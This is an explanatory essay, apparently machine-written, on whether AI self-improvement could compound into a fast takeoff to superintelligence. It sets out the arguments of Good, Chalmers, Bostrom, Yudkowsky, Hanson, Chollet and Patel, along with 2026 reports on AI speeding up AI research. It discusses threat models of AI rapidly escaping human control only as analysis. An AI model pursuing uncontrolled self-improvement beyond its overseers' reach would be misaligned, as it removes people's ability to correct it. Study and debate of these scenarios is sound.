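# Fast takeoff: do gains in intelligence compound into general superintelligence, and how far above humans can problem solving go?

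## What the dispute is about

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster because each improvement speeds the next. The phrase comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every kind of intellectual work in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Because designing machines is intellectual work, this machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

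Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he guessed that it would run on vast artificial neural circuitry. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) reproduces the full passage, which describes the machine as the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good also thought the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the argument does not depend on the date, and people still make it in nearly his words.

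Good's premises don't by themselves imply an explosion. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine designs a successor 10 points better than itself on some scale, that successor designs one 5 points better, the next gain is 2.5 points, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. To reach an explosion, the argument also needs premises about how large the later gains are, how long each one takes, and what "better" means.

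### Four claims in one

In the popular version of the idea, an AI will learn to improve itself and will soon far exceed everyone at everything. This combines several claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) separates three questions: which quantity is supposed to grow, whether its growth accelerates, and whether the growth ends in a break with previous human history. The last question can be divided again, because how far above humans AI can go is separate from how quickly it gets there. That makes four claims: generality, ceiling, compounding and speed.

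Generality is the claim that there is a single ability, general intelligence, that helps with many unlike problems, rather than a collection of separate skills. Good defined his machine as one that beats humans at all intellectual activities, so his argument doesn't have to show that skill at designing machines brings the other skills along. If abilities are separate, years of self-improvement might produce a superb AI researcher that is mediocre at medicine or diplomacy. Thorstad notes that several philosophers doubt whether the concept of general intelligence makes sense at all, or whether it applies to machines. He mentions one way to make it more definite, from the AI researcher François Chollet, who proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, after allowing for its prior knowledge, its amount of practice and the difficulty of the tasks. A system that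 has memorised a thousand tasks could still score badly on this measure.

The ceiling on a task is the best performance any system could reach with the information and resources available. One disputed claim is that there is a lot of room between human performance and the ceiling. An attentive child already plays noughts and crosses at the ceiling, so even a far more intelligent system could not beat that child. Nobody thinks science or engineering is that limited, but how far a system could surpass the best humans in these fields is unsettled, and the answer may differ from task to task. Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, so a low ceiling on most tasks would rule it out, however well gains in intelligence compounded.

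Advocates have tended to have in mind machines far more intelligent than any human. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Thorstad cites, considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whom Thorstad also cites, set their minimum at a hundred to a thousand times the human level. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is hard to know what a thousand times a person's intelligence would be. Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the claim that machine intelligence has grown by a factor of thirty-three million in fifty years, and asks what notion of intelligence could make that number both true and relevant.

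Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, distinguished weak from strong superhumanity. A mind like a human's that merely ran much faster would be weakly superhuman. Strong superhumanity would be a difference in the quality of thinking, which he admitted he could not describe precisely. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. Someone could accept that thinking can get much faster and still doubt that its quality can improve much.

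Compounding is the claim that gains feed further gains strongly enough to keep growth accelerating. It depends on recursive self-improvement (RSI), which broadly means AI helping to make better AI, however much of the work humans still do. Many people use the term more strictly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), for example, reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human intervention. The definition affects what people appear to disagree about. The strict definition makes RSI a threshold, so one can ask when AI will cross it. RSI in the broad sense is a matter of degree, and a coding assistant that saves an AI researcher an hour a week is already a weak case. The broad definition has the advantage of not assuming that the interesting effects begin only when humans are no longer involved.

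RSI in either sense is not enough for an explosion. The line of machines with halving gains improves itself at every step without human help, but it still levels off. An explosion depends on whether each round of improvement makes up for the growing difficulty of the next.

Even the word "accelerating" is ambiguous. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 in equal periods is growing exponentially. Thorstad points out that this growth accelerates only in the amount added each period, since the percentage rate stays the same. Most models of an intelligence explosion make the stronger assumption that the percentage rate itself keeps rising.

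The speed claim is that the change comes suddenly, or inside a single project. Takeoff means the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. In ordinary usage, a fast takeoff lasts months or less and a slow one lasts years or more, but writers draw these lines in different places. Thorstad reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast only if it happens within minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it takes months or years. A three-month takeoff, which is fast in ordinary usage, would be moderate by Bostrom's definition.

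Gains in intelligence can compound quickly or slowly. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. Growth is exponential in both cases, but much slower than in the scenario where a laboratory's machine surpasses everyone over a weekend.

A takeoff without jumps can still be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects to using *slow takeoff* to mean a process without jumps, and compares such a process to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still no place to ski. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that contains no jumps. It forecasts about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman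 AI following within another year. A government would have about one term of office to deal with these changes.

Whether one project pulls ahead of the rest also depends only partly on how long the takeoff lasts. A whole industry could advance together during a takeoff of a few months if ideas and models spread quickly between companies, while a firm with a modest lead could hold and widen it over many years if they don't. The literature often discusses the two questions together because a sudden breakthrough gives rivals little time to copy it.

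Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others, as Thorstad does. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level of it. But he rejects the claim that gains in intelligence compound, arguing that good ideas become harder to find as research proceeds. Evidence that AI systems are getting more general would therefore not answer his objection.

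### From Good to the company reports

Others had described the idea before Good, and he had said much the same thing himself six years earlier. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, 2012) traces the idea through several of these predecessors. In lectures in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann described a critical level of complexity for automata, or self-operating machines, below which a machine can build only machines simpler than itself. Above that level, the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and capable than itself. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to outstrip human powers. In 1959, Good already described a machine that designs a better machine and used the word "explosion". He added that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim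 of serving human beings.

Vinge's 1993 paper made "the Singularity" the common name for what would follow. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If he was wrong, he wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work it required, and there would be very powerful computers but no runaway growth in intelligence.

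The first long argument between informed opponents came in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a shared blog whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a live debate from 2011 and a later technical report by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI's abilities to stay flat below some threshold and rise sharply above it. Hanson compared such an AI with earlier tools that helped to improve tools, and saw no reason to expect one small team to take over the world. A commentator at Econlib, an economics website, agreed with Hanson that superintelligence would come gradually and in many places if it came, but was surprised that he found it plausible at all.

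Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a much wider public in 2014. Bill Gates strongly recommended it, according to the Financial Times, while some AI experts accused Bostrom of alarmism and said that a thinking machine was still several breakthroughs away. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the gradual view its best-known modern form in 2018. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a continuous acceleration shared by many groups is more likely than a breakthrough within a small group. Christiano also predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, a claim that economic statistics could one day confirm or refute.

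For most of this history nobody had a self-improving system to measure. That began to change in 2025 and 2026, when AI companies started to report how much AI was speeding up their own research and outsiders began to check those reports. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the company's recent progress was roughly twice as fast as before, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

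### The main positions

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others who follow Good hold that a sufficiently capable AI would improve itself at an accelerating rate and far surpass human ability. Some readers of the company data now think this process is close. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's assessment, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away.

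Hanson is the best-known defender of the view that capability comes from many small insights spread over many people and tools, which leaves no single ability for an AI to amplify. Christiano expects AI to transform the world, but he expects weaker systems to change it substantially before the strongest ones exist. Thorstad holds that AI research will meet diminishing returns, as other research has, so growth will not accelerate for long enough to produce general superintelligence. Others accept that AI can speed up the intellectual part of research but expect shortages of computing power and slow experiments to hold back the rest. Some people also doubt that AI could do much better than the best humans on the problems that matter most.

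These positions overlap, and some of their defenders are unsure of them. Christiano, a leading gradualist, still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of his later debate with Yudkowsky.

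## The case for an intelligence explosion

Good gave his argument in a few sentences. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) broke it into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can see which premise they have to deny. The paper defines "AI" as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" as superintelligence.

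### Chalmers's premises

The argument's premises are that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+ there will be AI++ soon after. Chalmers deliberately defines the timing loosely, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades, so the argument could be sound even if the takeoff is slow. He thinks "within years" would be a reasonable guess for the later steps, though, since an AI+ would probably run on hardware much faster than a brain.

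Each premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is something that stops a system from using a capacity it has, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a deliberate ban. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion trivial.

He offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it faster. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

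The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible. Copying a brain isn't extendible beyond a certain point either, because a more accurate copy isn't more intelligent. Machine learning looks extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Later developments support this part of the argument, since machine learning produced today's leading systems and companies have kept improving them in both ways. Humans could still be at or near a limit on intelligence, or on the ability to create it. Chalmers finds this implausible but doesn't claim to have ruled it out.

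The third premise contains Good's loop. The first system that is more intelligent than its creator exceeds it by some gap δ. If that system can build a successor that is better than itself by at least δ, and each successor can do the same, enough repetitions lead to superintelligence. For example, if each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, and superintelligence means a hundred times the human level, 49 generations are enough.

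The argument works only if increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*. He considers this the most promising place to attack the argument, and describes three ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, returns may diminish (as in a line of machines whose gains keep halving), or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. In his later reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on this thesis.

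The thesis only has to hold for one family of systems, over as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. That makes it easier to defend, but it is still an empirical claim, and Chalmers gives little direct evidence for it. It also depends on how one measures intelligence. Gains that are equal on one scale will shrink on some other scale, so the scale has to match what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent".

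Chalmers also has a version for readers who doubt that general intelligence exists. It requires an ability G that amplifies itself, so that systems with more G are proportionately better at making systems with G. Programming ability might be one example. It also requires an ability H, such as scientific reasoning, that people care about and that rises with G. If G explodes, so does H. This version avoids the word "intelligence", but it depends on the correlation between G and H. Chalmers says the correlation is more plausible for science than for happiness, and that a correlation found among humans might not hold among machines.

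A separate argument concerns speed alone. In 1996 Yudkowsky imagined that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and that AIs running on those computers then take over the design. The next doubling takes two calendar years, the one after takes one year, then six months, then three, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Yudkowsky no longer endorses the date he derived from this, and Chalmers notes that physical limits would stop the series at some point. Even so, a designer that runs on the hardware it designs gets faster whenever the hardware does. A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, although they would reinforce each other.

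### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) puts the proportionality thesis in terms of investment. A mind can spend its thinking on getting more computing power, building faster computers, or finding better algorithms for itself, and each of these gives it more or better thinking to spend. Yudkowsky names "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue, meaning how much thinking the mind gets back for each unit it puts in, and how that changes as the easy improvements run out.

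Firms and economies already use their gains to improve themselves, but they still depend on human brains, whose basic design has not changed in all of recorded history. A drug company puts its profits into better laboratories and training, and the improved laboratories help it earn the next round of profits. It can give its chemists better instruments and colleagues, but it cannot enlarge their working memory, so the same kind of brain has to solve the problems as they get harder.

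An AI that finds a better way to search for ideas can build that method into the system that does the next search. Yudkowsky argues that this makes past technological progress a poor guide to AI self-improvement. Computer chips became vastly faster over several decades as engineers' tools improved, but the engineers themselves did not think any faster. If they had sped up along with the chips, the same research would have taken less and less time.

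The comparison removes one reason to expect the loop to slow, but it doesn't show that the loop accelerates, since ideas may still get harder to find. Present-day AI also fits the picture of a mind rewriting itself only loosely. A language model helps write the code, choose the data and run the experiments for a successor, rather than editing its own network. The company then has to train that successor on a very large number of chips.

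Yudkowsky discusses human evolution, including how much ability came from a modest change to an ape's brain. He also discusses the history of chip speeds and chess programs, and how people interpret each of these cases differently. He doesn't claim to have measured the returns, but proposes that each side write down its return-on-investment curve so that everyone can see which curves past observations already contradict. Economists and AI researchers have since done some of this work.

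### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, whoever supplies it. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort each unit of improvement requires.

Suppose an AI starts with a capability score of 10. A human team puts 90 units of effort a month into improving it, and the AI adds as many units as its score. Recalcitrance, the effort needed to raise the score by one point, is fixed at 10 units. In the first month the total effort is 100 and the score rises by 10 points, to 20. In the second month the effort is 110 and the score rises by 11. Total effort grows by 10 percent a month, although the human team stays the same size.

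During the seventh month the AI's score passes 90, and from then on the AI contributes more to its own improvement than the humans do. Bostrom calls this point the *crossover*. After two years the score is about 895 and rising by almost 100 points a month. The humans alone would have brought it to 226 in that time.

The outcome depends heavily on recalcitrance. Suppose recalcitrance doubles when the score doubles. The first month's gain is still 10 points, but the second month's is 5.5, and the monthly gain then falls towards 1 point. The AI does nearly all the work on itself in this case too, but there is no explosion, so passing the crossover is not enough to cause one. If recalcitrance instead fell as the system improved, growth would be faster than exponential.

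Bostrom gives reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human level. A single missing insight could turn a weak system into a strong one. There might already be plenty of chips for an improved program to spread onto, and a system that has just learned to read well could absorb much of what humans have written. These are possibilities rather than measurements, and the formula can't predict which will occur. Thorstad, who treats Chalmers and Bostrom as leading philosophical defenders of the intelligence explosion, argues that they have not justified the growth assumptions they need.

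### Advantages of digital minds

Even an AI that reasons no better than a good human researcher would have advantages that no human has, most obviously speed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that current AIs already work about ten times as fast as people, and that because they can also work through nights and weekends, an automated researcher would do roughly fifty times as much in a week as a human one. Bostrom instead compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that run through about two billion cycles a second. That ratio is a less useful guide to how fast a machine thinks, since one thought may take any number of cycles.

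The second advantage is copying. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a researcher, and the next one takes just as long. Training an AI model is expensive, but once a company has one, it can run as many copies as it has chips for. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel argues that people overlook collective advantages like this, which don't depend on any single AI being very clever.

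Digital minds can also share what they learn. When a human expert retires, much of what they know goes with them, but a company can train one model on the experience of thousands of copies and then run the improved model everywhere. Today, models learn from experience this way mainly when the company trains a new version. A model that spends a month on a project doesn't become good at the job the way a new employee does. In June 2025, Patel himself called this lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck.

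Finally, developers can edit a model's design and test the result, which nobody can do with a brain. They can change one part, give the old and new versions the same thousand problems, and undo the change if the new version does worse.

Speed and copying provide more research labour of the same quality, and a great deal of mediocre research may not produce one important idea. They matter for the explosion argument because they start the feedback loop without requiring a leap in the quality of thinking. Editing and shared learning are more likely to improve that quality.

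### AI research as a checkable problem

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI will become good enough at AI research to start the self-improvement loop in between a couple of months and a couple of years. He expects AIs to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away.

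Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. He says models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. Patel says this took the model 88 hours. He thinks progress was this fast because answers in mathematics can be checked, which lets a model practise on enormous numbers of problems and learn from each success.

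The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that AI is automating proof but shows little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, and often care about a hard conjecture only because the attempt to prove it may produce new theory. An AI company wants a training recipe that works, whether or not anyone can explain it, so it would benefit greatly from the equivalent of working through thousands of conjectures. Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which appeared in 2017. Researchers already knew about its central component, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have put the pieces together two years earlier.

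*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers several of the many objections to the essay. Cindy Wu objected that before an AI can improve on a metric, somebody has to define one it can't game, and that turning vague goals into good metrics is most of the work of building general AI. Patel replies that good metrics exist. One is how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. Others are how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that learning methods tend to be useful beyond the task they were built for. For example, researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating images.

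Wu had also said that Patel assumed AI would supply the data. On this point, Patel cites a study he commissioned from Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. But most of the improvement in the data came from better filtering and better synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

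Patel's reply is persuasive for the early stage of training, where text prediction gives a clear score. It is weaker for skills like running a long project or judging which question is worth asking, which nobody can measure as well. The analogy is also imperfect because a computer can check a formal proof quickly, whereas testing whether a training recipe still works at full scale may take a very expensive training run.

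He also says his argument doesn't require AI to be general already. GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems, he says, but it can't be his video editor, and AIs are still worse than humans at almost everything. He expects narrow skill at AI research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and he expects the systems at the end of that year to be general. In Chalmers's terms, Patel is betting that G is skill at AI research and that nearly every other ability will improve as G does.

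### The September 2026 paper

Two months before Patel's essay, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) made a more cautious version of the case. Its many co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Several work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, so they know the work at first hand, but their employers also have a stake in how people see it.

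The case for an intelligence explosion focuses on software, because a company can put a better AI model to work on research almost at once, while a better chip may take years of factory building. In the proposed feedback loop, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce makes better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

Chan and colleagues estimate the potential size of that workforce from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on jobs lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's capacity would supply 20 million researcher-days of work every day. Allowing for an error of a factor of ten either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The calculation assumes that expert-quality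 AI would cost no more to run than today's systems, and current models have not yet reached that quality.

They also argue that if AI companies had only a tenth of their human researchers, progress would probably slow dramatically, so a great many more researchers should speed it up. The inference is reasonable, but the two cases aren't symmetrical, because ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips would spend time waiting for experiments and duplicating one another's work.

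Whether the loop accelerates depends on the returns ratio, which compares how much added research effort speeds up progress with how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the ratio is above 1, progress speeds up once AI does all the research. The group uses estimates by the researchers Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If the ratio equals the average of these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as today.

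That calculation assumes full automation, a constant ratio, and no other bottleneck. The estimates are also very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90 percent range includes values well below 1, at which progress would fade. The historical data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips, which would make the true ratio lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which could make the true ratio higher.

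The model also relies on an assumption much like Chalmers's proportionality thesis. If an improvement makes an AI cheaper to run, this assumption holds almost automatically, since halving the cost doubles the number of copies. The assumption is bolder if the improvement makes the AI more capable. The group then has to suppose that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, which it calls "potentially questionable".

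Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on computing power as mixed, and say there is only indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks would not block an explosion. They have no direct evidence on how much slow processes, such as training runs of three months or more, would delay progress. They say AI's productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. They conclude that an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one.

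People who follow the same evidence disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo sees a more than 50 percent chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, puts the chance at about 20 percent.

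### What would test each premise

The link between skill at AI research and other abilities depends on whether intelligence is general. Human mental test scores and comparisons between animal brains are relevant, but the most direct evidence is whether AI models that get better at one kind of task also get better at unrelated ones. Chalmers's extension premise, and the size of the gain his amplification premise requires, depend on how far above humans problem solving can go. Evidence on this comes from how far the best human performance falls short of the best possible in games, forecasting and science.

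Proportionality is harder to test, because nobody has yet watched several generations of AI design their own successors. The nearest substitute is the historical record of how much extra research effort each new gain has required. Data on chips, experiments and training times are relevant to "soon after", because each round of improvement could be slow even if the returns are strong. The internal records of AI companies show whether AI is already speeding up AI research. But even a large speed-up today would not settle the proportionality thesis, because a company could double its pace once and then find the next doubling much harder.

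## The case that there is no single ability to amplify

Bostrom's formula needs a single capability score for an AI, and Chalmers's argument needs at least one ability that amplifies itself and raises others. Some critics doubt that any such ability exists. They see intelligence as a collection of skills, and they think much of what lets people solve problems lies outside any one brain, in books, tools, companies and universities. If they are right, making an AI better at everything would mean improving thousands of separate things, and most of those improvements would do little for the rest.

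Hanson parodied the idea of a single ability with the word *betterness*. In his parody, someone discovers a theory of how to make things better, uses it to improve their health, income, work habits and the theory itself, and is soon far better than everyone at everything. Nobody expects a betterness explosion, because "better" is only a label for many unrelated improvements. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is likewise a label for average performance over many mental tasks. The parody doesn't prove him right, because some quantities are general. A faster processor, for example, speeds up nearly every program.

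### Content and architecture

Hanson's main argument distinguishes a mind's architecture from its content. Architecture is the general way a mind stores, searches and combines information, and content is everything it has learned, from the boiling point of water to how to calm an angry customer. Hanson summarised his position in *Debating Yudkowsky*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, after a live debate with Yudkowsky in 2011. He wrote that the key question is how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into architecture are. If several very large ones remain, a team that finds one could build an AI that finds another sooner than all its rivals combined. After a few such steps, the AI might learn more in a few weeks than the rest of the world knows.

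Hanson thinks insights that powerful are rare. Research finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Innovations with very wide uses are less common and usually need many small supporting ones, and an insight into thinking in general would have about the widest use possible. He adds that older AI researchers tend to see new architectures as rearrangements of old ones, and that most AI successes come when "hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously".

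Hanson and Yudkowsky's collected debate includes Douglas Engelbart's work as a historical test case. In 1962 Engelbart, a computer pioneer, proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the first computer mouse the public had seen, along with video conferencing and hypertext, the linked text that the web later used. Engelbart had foreseen much of what would make computers useful, and his team spent years on tools for its own work. But its members did not become radically more productive, and the team dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that making a tool effective takes thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

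Yudkowsky thinks a competitor's success depends on how quickly its output feeds back into its own next step. He believes this explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't, since the team's tools improved but its engineers' brains did not.

Yudkowsky also argued that there must be powerful insights into the architecture of minds still to discover, because humans completely outclass chimpanzees and because human reasoning has so many systematic faults. Hanson thinks humans dominate mainly because they can accumulate knowledge through culture, and he sees the faults largely as a tradeoff for thinking quickly and with little effort. His better point is that science allowed progress in many unlike fields at once, and it required enough people who could communicate with one another rather than a new kind of brain.

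The argument from content is weaker against an AI that can absorb existing content quickly. A large language model is trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, so a newcomer no longer has to rebuild the written part of human knowledge. Hanson expects future superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to vast content and computing resources, and he doubts that a single team could reach superintelligence by finding a better architecture.

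His other reason for doubting it is that improvements spread. In the 2008 debate he listed factors that determine how far the best competitor in an industry gets ahead of the others. A leader can pull far ahead if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if each win makes the next one easier. Rivals stay closer when they can see and copy one another's work, follow shared standards, or supply one another with parts. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added several of his own, so they disagreed mostly about which of them would hold for AI.

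### How the predictions of 2008 turned out

Hanson and Yudkowsky also made smaller predictions, which people began to score about fifteen years later. The easiest to judge concerned Cyc, a project to build a huge database of common-sense facts by hand. Hanson found it promising, while Yudkowsky thought it had almost no chance. Today's leading AI systems don't use it. Hanson also thought computer copies of human brains were slightly more likely to come first than AI that people had programmed, and Yudkowsky thought the opposite. Yudkowsky looks right so far, though both allowed for a very wide range of dates.

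Hanson did better on computing power. Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter much more than hardware, and guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or possibly even one from 1996. Between 2012 and 2020, developers doubled the computing power they used for machine learning about every six months, and most of the progress depended on that growth. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders reply that researchers would have got far on 2008 hardware if they had known today's algorithms. Even if so, someone who believed him in 2008 would have been very surprised by the next decade.

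People who have scored the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about who was right on how easily improvements would spread between AI systems. Yudkowsky expected designs to remain so different that improvements would be hard to transfer, which would help a leader stay ahead. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had in other industries. Most leading systems now use the transformer, and improvements to it help with text, speech and images. Some scorers consider this a clear win for Hanson. Others point out that developers mostly train new models from scratch, and that merging two models by averaging their internal numbers generally works only if both grew out of the same partly trained model. Both observations are correct. Methods have spread easily between projects, but the knowledge inside a particular model has been harder to move.

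People also disagree about whether AI needs what humans have already learned. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without any human games, and within three days it played far better than human players. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence that an AI can do without accumulated human knowledge. But GPT-4 and similar models, which can do far more kinds of things, learned from a significant fraction of everything people have written. Recent models also practice on problems with checkable answers, as Patel describes for mathematics, so they depend on both human writing and their own practice.

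One reader of the whole debate put Hanson slightly ahead, but said the two would be about even if Cyc counted heavily. Others thought Yudkowsky came off better, partly because Hanson's view gave little reason to expect that a single, fairly simple network could translate, write programs and explain jokes. Yudkowsky has since claimed credit for expecting simple designs to work across many domains. The text of the debate doesn't clearly support this, though he did say there that an AI able to do a human's research job could learn many other jobs. On whether intelligence is general, then, later developments count against Hanson more than his score on the other predictions suggests.

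### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, also argued against the idea of a single ability in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that every intelligent system is specialised, and that human intelligence is specialised for living as a human. A newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea would probably not survive more than a few days. In his view, intelligence comes from a brain, a body, an upbringing and an environment working together, so improving the brain alone would achieve little, much as speeding up one conveyor belt does little for a factory.

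Chollet also argued that hard problems are solved by civilisation, using language, books, computers and the labour of billions of people, rather than by individual brains. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing, little knowledge to learn from and few intellectual challenges. Even now, people with exceptionally high IQs don't solve major outstanding problems in proportion to their scores. Civilisation has been improving its own tools for thousands of years without an intelligence explosion. Chollet expected it to produce superhuman AI eventually, but argued that no single AI could then produce a better one by itself, any more than a single human can.

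Yudkowsky replied within weeks in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. He granted that humans might control an octopus's body badly by instinct, but argued that human intelligence is extremely broad, even if it may be specialised. With suitable controls, people learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, and they have walked on the Moon. Evolution prepared them for none of this, and an octopus can't do anything comparable.

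He thought the argument from high IQs generalized too far from a narrow range. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. All human brains follow nearly the same design, so we can learn little from their differences about what a very different design could do. Likewise, the fact that even the smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket doesn't show that no human could walk on the Moon.

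Yudkowsky used AlphaGo Zero to dispute the argument from civilisation. People built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, and new players learned from masters and from records of old games. No individual could have invented all of that alone and then beaten the champions, but AlphaGo Zero did so in three days. A single system can therefore get much further than civilisation on at least one problem, and Yudkowsky asked why designing AI should be different.

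One plausible answer is that Go has fixed rules, so a computer can play millions of games against itself and know who won each one. AI research has no such simulator, and a full-scale test of an idea can be very expensive. This difference makes Go weak evidence about how quickly an AI could improve AI, but it doesn't answer the objection to Chollet's general principle. Yudkowsky claimed only to have shown that Chollet's arguments fail, and said he was not trying to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

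In an interview that AI Podcast Clips published as *François Chollet*, Chollet has since called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing", but said that when one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. He has compared skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building roads to new places, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*.

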